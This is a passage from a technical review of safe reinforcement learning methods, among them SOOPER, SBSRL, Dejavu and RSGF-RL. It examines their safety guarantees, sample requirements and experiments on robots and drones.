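The benchmark here is the best policy that satisfies the true constraint, not just the best within a fixed number of steps from the seed. The proof splits each trial's regret into the ordinary regret of learning to plan with an imperfect model and the return lost because the safety test would interrupt even the optimal policy. These interruptions become rare once the model's uncertainty shrinks, provided the optimal policy stays some margin below the cost limit. The regret bound grows as that margin shrinks. This part of the proof also requires the prior policy's expected cost from every state to be no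 higher than the optimal policy's. That is a strong requirement for a policy trained in a simulator, because the policy has to recover from any state the learner reaches.

The average regret shrinks to zero only if γ_N grows more slowly than N^(1/7). By the earlier rate, a Matérn kernel meets this condition only if ν is more than three times the total number of state and action variables. A pendulum with two state variables and one action would need ν above 9, compared with 3/2 for the drone. A squared exponential kernel always meets the condition, but for the pendulum (ln N)^14 falls below √N only after about 10⁶⁰ trials, ignoring constants.

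The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller ran at 60 Hz, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the return, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues plot the mean and standard error over five repetitions. Even if none of the five contained a violation, that would rule out only failure rates above about 45% per session, at 95% confidence.

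In five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, SOOPER met the cost limit every time, and no competitor that also did so improved clearly more on the prior policy. SOOPER also met the limit when it learned from camera images and when it started from a policy trained only on recorded data. Like ActSafe's experiments, these used an ensemble of neural networks, whose error bands have not been proven valid.

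### What a limit on expected cost permits

Like SafeOpt's constraints, the cost limits in ActSafe and SOOPER apply to an average over runs. In ActSafe's Safety Gym experiments, the limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step run. If the cost of each step is at most 1, a policy could meet this limit while incurring the maximum cost of 1,000 in 2.5% of runs and no cost in the rest. An engineer with a robot near a glass case would want to limit the probability that the robot touches the case at all.

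One can express such a limit as a cost by assigning 1 to the first contact in a run and 0 otherwise. J_c is then the probability of a collision, and J_max = 0.01 permits a collision in 1% of runs. The state must record whether a contact has already happened, which introduces another jump into the dynamics. This 1% risk is in addition to the theorem's δ and accumulates over the runs of a session. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability constraints on particular states to future work.

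### Sampling possible dynamics

Vignola and colleagues argue that practical versions of the earlier algorithms lose the original guarantees because they replace the worst-case search with heuristics. Their algorithm, SBSRL (May 2026), draws M dynamics functions at random and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost is below a tightened limit under all of them.

This is safe if at least one sampled function is close enough to F. If every component of a sample is within ζ of the true one, the argument with normal noise shows that the predicted cost is wrong by at most H²·C_max·√d_x·ζ/σ. Subtracting this amount from J_max therefore covers the error. To have such a sample with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

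M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −d_x (B²/2 + φ(ζ)) ) ),

where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random function drawn from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of zero everywhere. Although random draws have an infinite norm, they can come arbitrarily close to a function with a finite one.

For four state variables, B = 2, δ = 0.05 and a one-in-twenty chance of staying within ζ, M is about 1.4 billion. With B = 4, it is 4 × 10¹⁹. Both figures are optimistic, because keeping the error in the cost below 1 over a run of 50 steps with a noise level of 0.1 requires ζ = 0.00002, and a random function has far less than a one-in-twenty chance of staying that close to zero. Vignola and colleagues call the requirement a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. However, the formal guarantee doesn't hold for experiments that use fewer samples or a hand-tuned multiplier.

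SBSRL explores by requiring each run to pass through enough uncertainty to be informative, rather than by adding a bonus to the reward, whose size would need tuning. If the policy with the best predicted return already meets this requirement, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, it looks for a more informative one.

Vignola and colleagues prove that with high probability every trial satisfies the limit on expected cost, and that the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy after a finite number of trials. They assume normal noise, a known bound on the norm of the difference between F and the prior model, a Lipschitz kernel and prior mean, and at least one initial policy that is safe by a margin for every plausible dynamics function. γ_N³ must also grow more slowly than N, which for a Matérn kernel means that ν must exceed the number of state and action variables.

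The reachable-set argument also applies here, with a continuous path of policies replacing SafeOpt's chain of grid settings. A policy is path-connected to the seed if one can change the seed into it continuously without leaving the set of safe policies. Suppose every policy along such a path stays below the cost limit by at least some margin. The algorithm first learns to predict, to within half that margin, the costs of the policies it has already certified. Policies slightly further along the path take nearly the same actions, so their predicted costs change only a little and remain below the limit. The algorithm can then certify them too, and if each step along the path has at least some minimum length, it reaches the end after finitely many steps.

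A separate island of safe policies still cannot be reached, for the same reason as before. If the robot starts directly in front of the pillar and the seed steers it past on the left, any gradual change to a route on the right passes through policies that hit the pillar. This applies to policies that always choose the same action in the same state, the kind Vignola and colleagues consider.

### Testing a new policy on data from the old one

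Two papers from November 2026 avoid using a smooth model of the machine. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) consider a machine that already runs a safe baseline policy. A simulator produces a candidate replacement policy, and they use their method, Dejavu, to decide whether the candidate is safe without running it on the machine.

Other methods for moving policies from a simulator to a machine depend more on the accuracy of a model. SafeAPT, for example, relies on a Gaussian process to choose among simulated policies. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy in many randomised simulators and penalises it wherever they disagree. The policy is safe on the real machine if the penalty covers the true mismatch between simulator and machine, but measuring that mismatch takes real data. Dejavu's safety guarantee does not depend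 on the quality of the simulator. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass.

The method relies on importance weighting. Suppose the baseline policy accelerates with probability 0.2 and brakes otherwise, and accelerating has an average cost of 0.5 while braking costs nothing. Its expected cost is 0.1. A candidate that accelerates with probability 0.4 would do so twice as often, so each recorded acceleration gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weighted average cost is 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the candidate's expected cost. In a run with several steps, the weight at step t is the product

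ρ_{0:t} = Π π̃(u_i | x_i) / π(u_i | x_i), with i running from 0 to t,

where π is the baseline and π̃ the candidate. The unknown dynamics cancel out because they are the same for both policies. The baseline must choose its actions partly at random, though, and must sometimes take every action the candidate might take. A fixed controller with two gains gives no information about other actions.

The product can vary enormously over a long run. If both policies draw actions from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means differ by 0.1 standard deviations at every step, the average squared weight after 100 steps is 2.7. With a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, it is about 8,100. A candidate therefore has to stay close to the baseline, and a large improvement may need a series of small replacements.

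Tangri and Calliess also cut off weights above a limit ρ_max, because the test needs a bounded quantity. Their theorem assumes that no weight exceeds the limit, which is false for normal distributions with different means. Cutting off large weights makes the candidate look safer than it is. The user can check for this by testing whether the weights still average 1 at every step after the cut-off.

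### Betting against an unsafe mean

The weighted costs give an estimate, and the test turns it into an upper bound. Dejavu rescales each run's weighted cost to a number Y_n between 0 and 1. For every possible mean m, it follows the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the costs will come out below m:

K_n(m) = K_{n−1}(m) · ( 1 + λ_n(m) · (m − Y_n) ).

The gambler chooses the stake λ_n(m) before seeing Y_n. If m is the true mean, the bet is fair, so the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, as in the proof of Chowdhury and Gopalan's band. When the money for some m reaches 1/α, the test rejects that m as too high. The upper bound is the largest m not yet rejected. It holds simultaneously after every run, so the user can check it as the data arrive and deploy the candidate as soon as the bound falls below the cost limit.

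A company that keeps replacing its policy needs many tests, so Dejavu divides a lifetime risk α into shares

α/((k + 1)(k + 2)), for k = 0, 1, 2, …,

which add up to α over an unlimited sequence. The table gives the first three shares for α = 0.05. The last column shows the fewest runs that could pass a test with the whole share if the cost limit is 5% of the largest possible weighted cost, every run costs nothing and the gambler makes the largest permitted bets.

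| k | Share of the risk | Fewest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.0083 | 94 |
| 2 | 0.0042 | 107 |

The number of runs rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the share. The weight limit, ρ_max, has a larger effect. Raising it from 1 to 10 makes the largest possible weighted cost ten times larger, so the first test would need at least 736 runs.

In Dejavu, each share covers all the tests that use the same baseline. The algorithm reserves half of the 0.025 for later attempts, so the first candidate is tested at a risk level of 0.0125. If the first candidate fails, the next is tested at 0.00625 and can use the data already collected. If the first candidate passes, its 0.0125 carries over and is added to part of the second share, which makes the next level 0.0181. The carry-over is valid because a safe candidate that passes has used up no risk. If an unsafe candidate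 passes, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later tests can't make that worse.

Dejavu guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, no policy it ever deploys exceeds the limit on expected cost. The guarantee requires bounded costs, the weight limit and a safe first policy, and any uncertainty about that policy's safety adds to the risk. It also requires that the designer has not used data from the current baseline to train or choose the candidates, because the same data is used to test them. It does not require a kernel, norm bound or Lipschitz constant. Dejavu does not guarantee a near-optimal policy. It tests whatever candidates come from the simulator, and one that passes could have a lower return than the baseline. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators.

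### Safe steps along a gradient

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the policy safe while changing its network weights θ a little at a time. Their algorithm is RSGF-RL. Let V(θ) be the constraint, with V(θ) ≤ 0 meaning safe. Each update moves the weights by h·ξ, where h is a step size and ξ is as close as possible to the direction that improves the return fastest, subject to

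p·V(θ) + ∇V(θ)ᵀξ + (q/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

The user chooses the positive numbers p and q. Well inside the safe region, V(θ) is strongly negative and the condition hardly restricts the step. At the boundary, it forbids any direction in which the constraint gets worse. If the gradient of V is Lipschitz with constant L_1 and h is at most q/L_1, the condition implies

V(θ + hξ) ≤ (1 − hp)·V(θ),

so for h ≤ 1/p a safe policy stays safe.

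RSGF-RL has to estimate V and its gradient from N runs of the current policy. Popular reinforcement learning methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) use estimates with a systematic error, or bias, because these vary less. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ all policies over K updates satisfy

V(θ_t) ≤ ζ + ε + (√d·ζ̃ + ε)² / ( 2p(q − L_1·h_max) ),

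where ζ and ζ̃ limit the bias in the constraint and in each component of its gradient, h_max is the largest step size, d is the number of weights and ε is the sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. Strict safety therefore requires tightening the constraint by the whole right-hand side. The result also assumes that every update has a direction that satisfies the condition.

The constraint can be the probability that the machine leaves a set of safe states at any time during a run, the kind of requirement that Wendl and colleagues leave open. But with 10,000 network weights, 1,000 updates, a total risk of 5%, ε = 0.05 and estimates no larger than 1 in magnitude, the theorem requires 164 million runs per update. If the permitted collision probability is 5%, an error of 0.05 is as large as the limit, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes 4.1 billion runs per update.

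RSGF-RL doesn't fit a smooth model, but it still uses a smoothness constant, L_1, to limit the step size. Finding a valid L_1 is still difficult, and underestimating it can make steps too long. The method also doesn't guarantee near-optimal return. Mestres and colleagues prove that it converges to approximate Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points, where no small safe change improves the return to first order. Such a point can be a poor local optimum.

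They trained policies in simulation and then ran them without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that the practical algorithm does not meet all the assumptions of the theory. Since training took place in a simulator, the bound would in any case apply to the simulated machine, and whether it holds for the real one depends on how closely the two agree.
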